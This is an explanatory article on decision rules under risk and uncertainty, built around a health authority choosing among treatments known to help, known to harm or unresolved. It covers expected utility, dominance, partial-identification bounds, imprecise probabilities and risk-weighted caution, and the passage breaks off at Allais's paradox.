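# Choosing among actions known to help, known to harm, or unresolved: decision rules under risk and uncertainty

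## The decision problem and the ideas needed to state it

Decision theory is the study of how a person or an organisation should choose when the result depends on facts they do not know. It grew out of work on gambling, statistics and economics, and philosophers and economists now both study it. They mostly take the chooser's aims as given and ask which choice fits them best. A common problem in practice is that some available actions help, some do harm, and some could do either.

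A health authority might have to choose among three treatments for a disease, where it can adopt only one, for all patients, or none. Large trials show that treatment A helps modestly. Treatment B harms patients. Treatment C is new, and it is far better than A if C's developers are right about how the disease works, but worse than no treatment if they are wrong.

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, lists what anyone comparing public policies has to settle: what counts as social welfare, which actions are feasible, and what people know about the effects of each action. The first is a matter of values and the last a matter of science. In one of his examples, which resembles the authority's problem, a doctor can either keep a patient at risk of illness under surveillance or treat the patient aggressively. Aggressive treatment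 prevents more illness but has side effects. To choose, the doctor needs to know how large both effects are, not just that they exist.

### Actions, states and outcomes

The usual way to state such a problem comes from *Foundations of Statistics* by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant to the choice. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person choosing, and it can include the well-being of others. An action assigns one outcome to each state.

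Savage gives the example of a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Breaking it into a saucer first gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away gives a five-egg omelet for certain, but wastes the sixth egg if it is good.

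Under this definition, two actions with the same outcome in every state are the same action. A plan also counts as a single action, so "give C for three months and stop if patients get worse" is a different option from "give C". Savage thought it ridiculous to take this to the limit and choose one plan for an entire life. People reduce their problems to what he called small worlds, and he admitted that he could not state general rules for doing this.

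The authority's small world has two states and four actions:

| Action | Favourable state | Unfavourable state |
|---|---|---|
| A (known to help) | 2 | 2 |
| B (known to harm) | −1 | −2 |
| C (unresolved) | 10 | −4 |
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 |

The numbers measure patients' welfare relative to doing nothing, so N scores 0 in both states. The favourable state, in which C's developers are right, has probability p. The evidence on C is compatible with any p from 0.2 to 0.7.

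### Utility and expected utility

A utility is a number that represents how much the chooser values an outcome. Sometimes only the order of the numbers matters, but when evaluating a gamble, the distances between them matter too. If the 10 in C's row were a 3, the outcomes in the table would keep their order from worst to best, but C would be a much worse bet.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure these distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. So Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up their scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

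In the authority's table, A's value of 2 is 6/14, or 3/7, of the way from the worst outcome (−4) to the best (10). If the welfare numbers are also utilities, the authority is indifferent between A and a lottery with a 3/7 chance of the best outcome and a 4/7 chance of the worst. A cautious authority might prefer A to this lottery, in which case the welfare numbers are not its utilities.

The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Lotteries also give no way to compare one person's utility with another's, so an authority that weighs one patient's gain against another's loss must assume that the two are comparable. Economists who use utilitarian welfare functions make this assumption openly, as Manski describes, and add up the welfare of different people.

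The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the action's outcome there:

EU(action) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the action in that state)

For C this comes to 10p − 4(1 − p), or 14p − 4. Suppose the authority knows that p is 0.6. Then

EU(C) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−4) = 6 − 1.6 = 4.4.

A is worth 2 whatever p is, N is worth 0, and B is worth −1.4. An authority that maximises expected utility therefore chooses C by a wide margin. The calculation already includes the four-in-ten chance of doing harm. When the probability is known, C is an ordinary gamble, like a bet on a coin with a known bias.

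One old argument for maximising expected utility is that people who do so come out ahead in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that such arguments have somewhat fallen out of favour. They also give little reason to maximise expected utility to an authority that will make this particular choice only once.

The other argument starts from conditions on preferences. Completeness requires the chooser to rank every pair of actions, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that someone who ranks C at least as high as A, and A at least as high as N, also ranks C at least as high as N. A continuity condition rules out outcomes of infinite value. In Savage's version, the last condition is the sure-thing principle, which requires that a choice between two actions not depend on states in which they give the same outcome.

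Savage motivates the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage proved that anyone who meets these conditions and a few more technical ones ranks actions by expected utility, for some utilities and some probabilities.

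### Four kinds of uncertainty

Now take away the assumption that the authority knows p. Ordinary speech has one word, "uncertain", for several quite different situations.

If the authority knows the probabilities but not the outcome, it faces risk, as in the calculation at p = 0.6. If its only evidence is a few small trials that disagree, and p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.7, it faces ambiguity, which many economists call Knightian uncertainty. More and better trials would narrow the range.

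Trials may not resolve indeterminacy, where there is no settled fact or ranking to discover. Suppose C lengthens life and dulls memory. The authority could learn exactly how often each effect occurs and still be unable to say whether a patient with both is better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly questions whether a rational person should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty.

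Finally, C might have an effect that nobody has listed. Savage dealt with doubts about outcomes by adding states. A cook who wonders whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet has four states to consider instead of two. This handles any doubt the cook has had, but an effect that nobody has thought of has no column in the table, so it can't be assigned a probability.

### Knight's distinction and the subjectivist reply

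The distinction between risk and ambiguity goes back to the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Knight based this distinction on three types of probability judgement. The first comes from reasoning alone, such as the chance of rolling a six with a fair die. The second comes from counting cases, as when an insurer counts how many buildings of a given class burn down in a year. The third is an estimate. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has to rely on one because he cannot work out the chance of success by reasoning alone and no group of cases is similar enough to count.

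Knight thought these types differ only by degree, since nothing is wholly unique. Treatment C is near the manufacturer's end of this range. The authority could look up how often new drugs succeed, but it would have to decide which of those drugs resemble C.

The distinction mattered to Knight because measurable risks can be pooled. An insurer with thousands of similar buildings turns unpredictable fires into a steady annual cost. Pooling removes almost all measurable risk from business, so profit comes from the uncertainty that no one can pool. But for a single decision, Knight wrote, the distinction makes no difference to conduct, because people turn their opinion into a fraction and treat it like any other probability. In his example, someone who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls has to bet as if the chances were even, although the true proportion may be three to one.

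Ramsey and Savage went much further, holding that a consistent person has a probability for every event and that others can infer it from the person's choices. Savage imagines someone holding a brown egg and a white egg. An experimenter offers him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. The test requires no frequencies or introspection, but it does require that he pick the same egg whatever the size of the prize, which Savage makes a postulate. With one further postulate about how finely a person can divide up events, such comparisons determine a single probability for each event.

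*On rereading Savage* (2021) gives a subjectivist argument that people must hold probabilities that are not long-run frequencies, because they bet on particular elections, each of which happens only once. Savage also argued that someone who allows only frequencies cannot call it improbable that France will become a monarchy within ten years. Nor can that person work out which of several actions is the most promising, which is what the health authority needs to do.

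This last point is strong, but it does not show that the authority has a single value of p. Anyone can press the authority to choose between C and a bet on a coin. Whether its answer reveals a probability depends on whether its preferences are complete. If "prefers" only means "picks when made to pick", they are automatically complete. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most philosophers take a preference to be a considered judgement. In that sense, the authority may have no preference between the two, and its answer may be close to arbitrary.

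Savage considered letting some pairs of actions go unranked. He guessed that the idea would prove unproductive, but said that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Theories that replace the single probability with a set of probabilities explore this idea. Savage also acknowledged that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others.

Another of his examples is a problem for Knight's even odds. An urn contains two balls, each black or white. A mixed pair has a probability of 1/3 if the three possible contents (two white, two black, one of each) are equally likely, but 1/2 if the four ways of colouring the individual balls are equally likely. Someone who knows nothing more about the urn has no reason to prefer either count.

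In *Savage Revisited*, Glenn Shafer (1986) took a more modest view of subjective expected utility. He argued that analysing a decision this way means comparing it with a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and that the comparison may or may not be convincing. For treatment C, the comparison is rather weak. If the authority settles on a probability of 0.45, the middle of its range, C has an expected utility of 2.3, which is higher than A's. If it settles on 0.42, C's expected utility is 1.88, which is lower than A's. The trials give no reason to prefer either probability, yet the choice of treatment depends on which one the authority uses.

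### Beliefs and attitudes

Suppose three officials vote against C. One of them thinks p is about 0.3. At that probability C is worth 0.2 and A is worth 2, so her pessimism about p is enough to make her prefer A, even if she isn't especially cautious.

Her colleague would vote against C even if he knew that p was 0.6. He is risk averse, since he prefers a certain 2 units of welfare to an uncertain outcome that averages 4.4. Either he values an extra unit less when patients already have a lot of welfare, in which case the table's numbers are not his utilities, or he gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability. There are decision rules for both kinds of risk aversion.

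The third official would accept C if she knew that p was 0.45. She refuses because she knows only that p lies between 0.2 and 0.7. This is ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn examples are the classic illustration.

The three officials vote the same way, but different things would change their minds. New data could persuade the official with the low estimate, and a large trial could persuade the one who dislikes ambiguity, even if it put p at exactly 0.45. The risk-averse official already accepts a favourable probability, so he disagrees with the others about how much a bad result should count. Knight had already separated the uncertainty a person feels from that person's attitude towards it, remarking that some people will hardly take chances at all while others seem to enjoy them. He did not, however, separate dislike of a gamble from dislike of not knowing the odds.

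### Dominance

The authority can rule out some actions without settling any of this. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. A gives 2 in both states, while B gives −1 and −2, and N gives 0 in both. So A dominates B and N, and the authority can rule them out.

The three officials can all agree to this because the comparison doesn't depend on probabilities or on attitudes to risk or ambiguity. Savage derived the principle from his postulates and pointed out that it also appeals to statisticians who distrust personal probability, because people who agree about which outcomes are better must also agree about certain choices, however much their beliefs differ. Dominance reasoning can mislead when an action influences which state occurs, but that isn't a problem here because A's worst outcome is better than the best outcome of B or N.

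Dominance is also a weak principle. It cannot rule out C, which beats A by 8 in the favourable state and loses to it by 6 in the unfavourable one. C does not even dominate B, the treatment known to harm, because C yields −4 in the unfavourable state and B yields −2.

That leaves the authority to choose between A and C. Their expected utilities are equal when 14p − 4 = 2, or p = 3/7 (about 0.43). The evidence is consistent with values of p on both sides of that point. At p = 0.2, C does harm on average, with an expected utility of −1.2. At p = 0.7, its expected utility is 5.8, nearly three times that of A.

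## Sorting actions by what the evidence settles

The authority can sort its options by the lowest and highest expected effects that the evidence allows for each action, compared with doing nothing. An action is known to help if its lowest expected effect is above zero, known to harm if its highest is below zero, and unresolved otherwise.

A's expected effect is always 2, so A is known to help. B's expected effect is p − 2, which runs from −1.8 at p = 0.2 to −1.3 at p = 0.7, so B is known to harm. Over the same range, C's expected effect runs from −1.2 to 5.8 and changes sign at p = 4/14, or about 0.286, so C is unresolved.

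The test classifies actions by their average effects. If new trials ruled out every p below 0.3, C's lowest expected effect would be 0.2 and C would count as known to help, although it would still harm patients in the unfavourable state. This would not establish that C is better than A, because C's expected effect is positive above p = 0.286 but exceeds A's only above p = 3/7. Checking whether two actions' ranges overlap is a different test, which belongs with the rules that permit several actions. An action whose range starts at exactly zero counts as unresolved, even though it does no harm on average.

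### Where bounds come from

So far the range for p has been given. In practice, researchers have to work it out from data, and Manski has spent much of his career on methods for doing this. A quantity is partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it down to a set of values but not to a single value.

Suppose a hospital records whether each patient recovered (1) or not (0). Doctors treated 60% of the patients, and 70% of those recovered. Of the 40% left untreated, 50% recovered. The 0.2 difference in recovery rates may not be the effect of the treatment, because the doctors chose whom to treat and may have picked patients who would have done well anyway.

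The average effect is the recovery rate if everyone were treated, minus the rate if nobody were. The records show only part of each rate. For either option t,

E[y(t)] = E[y(t) | received t] × P(received t) + E[y(t) | did not receive t] × P(did not receive t).

The hospital knows every term on the right except E[y(t) | did not receive t], the recovery rate that patients would have had under the option they did not get. Without further assumptions, this could be anything from 0 to 1. Filling in the extremes gives:

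- If everyone were treated, the rate would be at least 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and at most 0.42 + 0.4 = 0.82.
- If nobody were treated, it would be at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and at most 0.20 + 0.6 = 0.80.

The lowest possible effect is therefore 0.42 − 0.80 = −0.38, and the highest is 0.82 − 0.20 = 0.62.

This interval has a width of 1 whatever the numbers. The data don't show how untreated patients would have fared with treatment or how treated patients would have fared without it, and these two groups make up the whole population. The interval also always includes zero, since the data cannot rule out that every patient would have had the same result either way. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) proves this for outcomes between any two limits, and concludes that such data alone cannot reveal the sign of an average effect. If some patients received a third treatment, the interval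 is wider.

The records still halve the range of possible effects, which ran from −1 to 1 before the hospital saw them (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023). Manski separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. A million more records of the same kind would let the hospital estimate the 0.7 and the 0.5 to several decimal places but would not narrow the interval.

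### What assumptions buy

A randomized trial can close the gap if all patients follow their assigned treatment and stay until the end. The two groups are then alike on average, so each group's outcomes show what would have happened to the other group under the same treatment, and the effect is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. An analyst could get the same answer from the hospital's records by assuming that the doctors' choices were unrelated to how patients would fare. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside a well-run trial.

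Weaker assumptions lie in between. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes one that Manski and John Pepper used to study how returning to school affects wages. The assumption is that people who choose a treatment would, on average, do at least as well as those who don't, whether both groups were treated or neither was. For the hospital, this would mean that doctors treated the healthier patients. One could also assume the reverse, or that the treatment harms nobody.

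| Assumption | Lowest effect | Highest effect | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.38 | 0.62 | Unresolved |
| The treatment harms no patient | 0 | 0.62 | Unresolved |
| Doctors treated the healthier patients | −0.38 | 0.20 | Unresolved |
| Doctors treated the sicker patients | 0.20 | 0.62 | Known to help |
| Doctors chose patients at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | Known to help |

The fourth row assumes that doctors treated the sicker patients. At least 70% of the healthier, untreated patients would then have recovered with treatment, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of at least 0.42 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.70. At most 50% of the treated patients would have recovered without treatment, so treating nobody would give a rate of at most 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50. Treatment therefore helps if the assumption holds, although the records alone could not settle the sign of its effect.

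An assumption about how people were assigned to treatments can reverse the conclusion about which treatment is better. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, describes a study in which he and Daniel Nagin used Utah records to compare confining juvenile offenders in residential facilities with treating them elsewhere. With no assumption about how judges chose sentences, they could draw only weak conclusions. If judges chose whichever sentence made reoffending less likely, the records suggested that confining all offenders would lead to more crime than confining none. The records suggested the opposite if judges confined only the higher-risk offenders.

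Combining groups can also narrow bounds. In an example of Manski's, three clinicians' records put patients' probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the probability is the same for all three clinicians' patients, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third intervals alone determine this range, although the first is the narrowest of the three.

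Suppose untreated patients survive with a probability of 0.45. Based on the first clinician's own records, the effect of treatment on that clinician's patients is between −0.05 and 0.25, which is unresolved. The combined interval is 0.05 to 0.15, so treatment is known to help. But the positive lower bound comes entirely from the third clinician's patients, and if they were younger or less ill, it is very weak evidence about the first clinician's patients.

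An analyst who doubts that the patients are exactly alike can assume that they are roughly alike. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, call this a bounded-variation assumption and describe its use in research on how capital punishment affects murder rates. If the three survival probabilities can differ by up to 0.05, the interval for the first clinician's patients widens to 0.45–0.65. If they can differ by up to 0.1, it returns to 0.4–0.7, so combining the records no longer narrows it.

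Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. The law doesn't determine where to stop adding assumptions. He advises reporting the bounds first with no assumptions, then adding one assumption at a time, so that readers can see which assumption produces which conclusion and stop at the last one they believe.

### Sets of probabilities

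The hospital's bounds apply directly to an effect, while the authority's range for p describes how likely each state is. More generally, a person's uncertainty can be represented by a set of all the probability distributions they treat as compatible with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Each member calculates an expected value for C, and the smallest and largest results are C's lower and upper expected values, −1.2 and 5.8. An action is known to help if every member gives it a positive expected value.

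Each member's probabilities for the two states have to be used together. Across the committee, the probability of the favourable state ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, and that of the unfavourable state from 0.3 to 0.8. Combining the two lowest figures, and then the two highest, would give A a value between 1 and 3, even though every member knows it is worth exactly 2.

One argument for using sets of probabilities is that evidence is often too thin to support a single number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, gives two standard examples, although she rejects the conclusion that others draw from them. In Adam Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This gives no reason to prefer 0.44 to 0.21 or 0.78 as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. In the other example, a coin comes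 from a factory that can make coins of any bias. Someone might give heads a probability of 0.5, but that is also the right probability for a coin that has landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses, so a single number reflects the balance of the evidence but not the amount.

Another argument is that single numbers are arbitrarily precise. In the Encyclopedia's example, someone gives a probability of 0.75 that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, but it's unclear why they should choose 0.75 over 0.75001. The philosopher Mark Kaplan concluded that people who insist on a determinate probability for every hypothesis aren't giving evidence its due.

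The usual reply is that anyone who is pressed can name a best guess. But the evidence may not favour that number over its neighbours, as with the authority's choice between 0.42 and 0.45. Carr's better argument is that the ends of an interval are arbitrary too. If the toothpaste evidence cannot single out 0.44, it can hardly single out the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over one from 0.2 to 0.80001. Defenders of sets could answer that several intervals are reasonable, but defenders of single numbers could then say the same of several numbers. Carr's alternative is to hold a precise probability while being unsure which one the evidence supports.

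Carr's argument works well against its target, the claim that thin evidence makes single numbers irrational. It is less of a problem for sorting, which needs only the weaker claim that the evidence allows more than one number. The exact ends of the range often make no difference. C is unresolved whether p ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 or from 0.19 to 0.71. The lower end would matter if it were close to 0.286, and then the authority should admit that C is a borderline case. A single best guess puts almost every action into one of the two settled groups. At p = 0.45, for example, C would count as a known benefit, just as A does.

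### Reading "not significant" as "no effect"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if a treatment had no effect. A non-significant result means the data would not be very surprising in that case, but they might be just as unsurprising if the treatment had a large effect.

*Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, a 2019 comment in *Nature*, compares two studies of the same health risk. Both estimated that an exposure raised the risk by 20%. The first study's 95% confidence interval ran from a 9% to a 33% increase, so its result was statistically significant. The second study was less precise. Its interval ran from a 3% decrease to a 48% increase, so its result was not significant. People who called the second result "no association" were dismissing a possible 48% increase. On the three-way test, the first study shows a known harm and the second leaves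 the matter unresolved, though most of its interval is on the harmful side. Unlike the hospital's bounds, these intervals would narrow with more data.

The mistake is very common in psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly said the study might have missed a real effect. The first range includes softer wording, such as calling two groups "similar", but an estimated 54% to 62% of articles claimed outright that the effect was absent in the population.

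The three-way test has no group for actions with no effect, and hardly needs one. Murphy and colleagues cite the statistician John Tukey's remark that the effects of two things always differ at some decimal place. A good study can show that an effect lies between, say, −0.01 and 0.01. The effect's sign is then unresolved, but it matters very little.

Significance tests cause further problems when people use them to choose treatments. By convention, they keep the existing treatment unless a trial rejects the hypothesis that the new one is no different, so they turn down unresolved treatments along with useless ones. Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have three objections to this method. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is, and nothing in the theory justifies this imbalance. The method also ignores how much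 harm each error would do, and it is hard to apply to more than two treatments.

The second objection is the most serious for a treatment like C. If C does harm, a 5% chance of adopting it gives an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 compared with doing nothing. If C works, a 20% chance of rejecting it gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, ten times as much. Manski and Tetenov would replace the test with minimax regret, which takes the size of these losses into account.

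### False certainty

Analysts can also make an unresolved action look settled by reporting one number where the evidence supports a range. Manski calls this "incredible certitude". In March 2010 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, predicted that a health care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, predicted that it would raise them by $562 billion. Neither gave a range. A reader who took both forecasts seriously would have to classify the reform's effect on the deficit as unresolved.

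Manski found a similar clash over drug policy in the 1990s. The research organisation RAND estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1% through action in the countries that produce it would cost $783 million. The Institute for Defense Analyses put the cost of a comparable policy at a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Politicians on each side quoted the study they preferred. A committee that Manski chaired examined the assumptions behind both studies and concluded that neither was a sound basis for policy.

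He blames the habit mainly on incentives, since journals reward strong findings and officials want simple answers. President Lyndon Johnson, in a possibly apocryphal story, told an economist who had offered him a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." But British officials do use ranges. The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as a spread of probabilities since 1996, and government departments have had to state upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

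Some people also defend picking one answer on principle. By Occam's razor, scientists should prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, and the economist Milton Friedman thought they should choose one hypothesis even if the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski replies that nobody has shown that this leads to better decisions. If the authority followed this approach, patients' health would depend on whether C's developers have a simpler account of the disease than their critics. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), Manski accepts that false certainty may have some appeal in a few limited contexts, but not as a general practice.

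### Bounds that exclude nothing

The opposite mistake is to allow so wide a range of probabilities that the sorting is almost useless to the authority. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, C's expected effect would run from −4 to 10. An action would then be known to help only if it helped in every state, and nearly every real treatment would be unresolved. If outcomes have no upper or lower limit, data without assumptions give no bounds.

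In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and Tukey suggested a cautious way to analyze surveys with missing answers, which was to assume nothing about what those answers would have been. By 1977 Cochran thought the resulting margins of error were too large to be useful. Manski replies that a wide bound is itself a finding, and that researchers who get one should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like.

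That is right when the width reflects real ignorance, but a range can also be wide because it includes possibilities that the evidence already counts against. Dominitz and Manski explain that people who consider too few possible states will wrongly dismiss some actions as dominated, while people who consider too many will keep some actions they could have dismissed. Bounds also don't cover effects that nobody has listed.

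Very wide sets of probabilities can also stop people from learning. Suppose someone with the factory coin admits every possible opinion about its bias. After fifty heads in a row, some opinions in the set will still give tails a probability close to 1 on the next toss, because they started with enough confidence that the coin favours tails. The range for the next toss therefore stays at 0 to 1 however many heads come up. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, discusses this problem for the view that a set should include everything compatible with the evidence, and Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues against using such wide intervals at all. To avoid the problem, a person has to assume, before seeing any tosses, that some of the opinions that would barely change can be excluded.

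The authority therefore has to justify its range for p as well as report it. To classify C as unresolved, it must justify including values between 0.2 and 0.286, where C does harm on average. If the only support for those values is one small trial with many dropouts, C's classification depends on how much the authority trusts that trial. Lowering the top of the range from 0.7 to 0.5 would make C less attractive but leave it unresolved.

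## Choosing when the probabilities are known: attitudes to risk

Suppose a large trial shows that p is exactly 0.6, so C's expected welfare is 4.4 and A's is 2. An authority that still prefers A is risk averse, like the official who voted against C at that probability. Its risk aversion can come from its utilities or from the weight it gives to bad outcomes.

### Caution in the utilities

The explanation based on utilities goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, who noticed in 1738 that an extra sum of money brings less satisfaction the more one already has. He proposed that people should maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth rather than their expected wealth. A utility function with this shape is called concave, and anyone who has one would rather receive a gamble's average payoff for certain than take the gamble.

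Suppose the authority's utility for a welfare level x is u(x) = −exp(−x/5). The values are all negative, but this doesn't matter because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary.

| Welfare | −4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | −2.226 | −1 | −0.670 | −0.135 |

Raising patients from −4 to 0 adds 1.226 to utility, while raising them from 0 to 10 adds only 0.865. At p = 0.6,

EU(C) = 0.6 × (−0.135) + 0.4 × (−2.226) = −0.971,

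which is lower than A's −0.670. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. For C it is just under 0.15, so this authority barely prefers C to doing nothing. It would choose A at any p below about 0.74.

Economists usually measure this kind of caution with an index that Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed in the 1960s:

Arrow–Pratt index at x = −u″(x) / u′(x)

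The second derivative, u″, measures how quickly the value of an extra unit falls, and dividing by u′ removes the arbitrary unit of utility. The authority's index is 1/5 at every level of welfare. For a small gamble, half the index times the variance is roughly what a person would give up to avoid the risk, so the authority would give up about 0.1 units to avoid winning or losing one unit on a coin toss. C is too big a gamble for this approximation, but the choice still depends heavily on the index. If the index were 1/10, with u(x) = −exp(−x/10), C's certainty equivalent would be 2.02 and the authority would choose C.

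It isn't obvious why the authority should have either function. Diminishing utility is plausible for money, since people buy what they need most first, but the table's numbers measure welfare. If a unit is a year of healthy life for a thousand patients, the patients who get the tenth unit benefit as much as those who got the first.

### Rabin's calibration theorem

Even for money, diminishing utility is a poor explanation of everyday caution. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, that under expected utility even slight aversion to modest gambles implies an absurd aversion to large ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who would reject a 50-50 chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, must also reject a 50-50 chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

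Rejecting the small bet means the next $110 is worth no more to the person than the last $100. Since utility is concave, a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of the next $210, because the person rejects the bet at every level of wealth. After a hundred such steps, or $21,000, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. The value of an extra dollar falls so fast that no prize can make up for a loss of $1,000.

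The authority with the exponential utility function has the same problem. If C's best outcome were much better than 10, the first term in its expected utility would rise towards zero but never reach it, so the total would stay below −0.890, which is less than A's utility of −0.670. At p = 0.6 the authority would therefore choose A however good C's best outcome was. It would turn down a 60% chance of ten million for a sure 2, which is unreasonable even though turning down a 60% chance of 10 may be reasonable.

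Some economists concluded from the calibration argument that theories based on loss aversion should replace expected utility. *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion* argues that this does not follow, because the argument either has no general implication for expected utility or is a problem for every theory in which extra money has diminishing value, including theories of loss aversion.

### Caution in the weights

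The Encyclopedia uses two coffee drinkers to show that people can be cautious about risk for reasons other than the utilities they assign to outcomes. Both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of none or two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but will give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at something very valuable. Under expected utility theory, both must get less utility from the second cup than from the first, which seems wrong for the second drinker.

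A theory can represent her attitude by giving good outcomes less weight than their probability. The simplest way is to transform each probability separately, for example by squaring it, but this violates dominance. An action that gives 2 or 2.1 on the toss of a coin is at least as good as A in both states, yet its value would be 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2.1 = 1.025, about half of A's. John Quiggin avoided this in 1982 by making an outcome's weight depend on its rank among the action's possible outcomes. Such rules are called rank-dependent.

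The philosopher Lara Buchak extended Quiggin's rule to subjective probabilities in her book *Risk and Rationality*, and called the result risk-weighted expected utility (REU). Briggs (2015), in a review also titled *Risk and Rationality*, notes that Buchak intends REU as an account of ideal rationality, not a description of how people choose.

To use the rule, put an action's outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. Then

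REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of xᵢ or better) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), summing from i = 2 to n.

The person starts from the worst outcome, which is the least they can get, and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the rule is the same as expected utility. A cautious person has a convex risk function, such as r(p) = p², which gives unlikely improvements disproportionately little weight.

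In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak evaluates a gamble with utilities of 3, 5 and 6 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 4.8. With the risk function r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14.

If the authority uses this risk function and takes the welfare numbers as utilities,

REU(C) = −4 + 0.6² × 14 = 1.04.

A is still worth 2, so the authority chooses A. C matches A when −4 + 14p² = 2, which requires a success probability p of about 0.65, compared with 0.43 under expected welfare. With this risk function, a gamble is worth the average result of trying it twice independently and keeping the worse outcome. Two tries of C both succeed with a probability of 0.36, and otherwise the worse outcome is −4, so the average is again 1.04.

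This kind of caution does not grow absurdly with the stakes. Someone with r(p) = p² and constant utility for money accepts an even-odds bet only if the possible gain is more than three times the loss. They reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $3,100. But they also refuse to risk one cent for an even chance of gaining two. Abandoning expected utility is therefore not a complete answer to Rabin, and Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like his apply to non-expected-utility theories in general.

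### Maximin as the limiting case

Higher powers of p make the rule more cautious. With r(p) = p³, C is worth about −0.98, and with r(p) = p¹⁰, about −3.9. If r(p) is zero for every p below 1, only the worst outcome counts, so C is worth −4 and the rule is maximin. With exponential utility, C's certainty equivalent also approaches −4 as the Arrow–Pratt index increases without limit.

| Rule | Source of caution | Sure amount as good as C at p = 0.6 | C beats A if |
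|---|---|---|---|
| Expected welfare | None | 4.4 | p > 0.43 |
| Expected utility, u(x) = −exp(−x/5) | Extra welfare matters less when patients already have more | Just under 0.15 | p > 0.74 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Worse outcomes get extra weight | 1.04 | p > 0.65 |
| Maximin | Only the worst outcome counts | −4 | p = 1 |

An authority that follows maximin would reject C even at p = 0.999. This is hard to defend when the authority knows the probability, though maximin is more defensible when nobody does.

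### Allais's choices

The economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices in 1953 that no utility function can explain. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets and four possible sets of prizes:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L2 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
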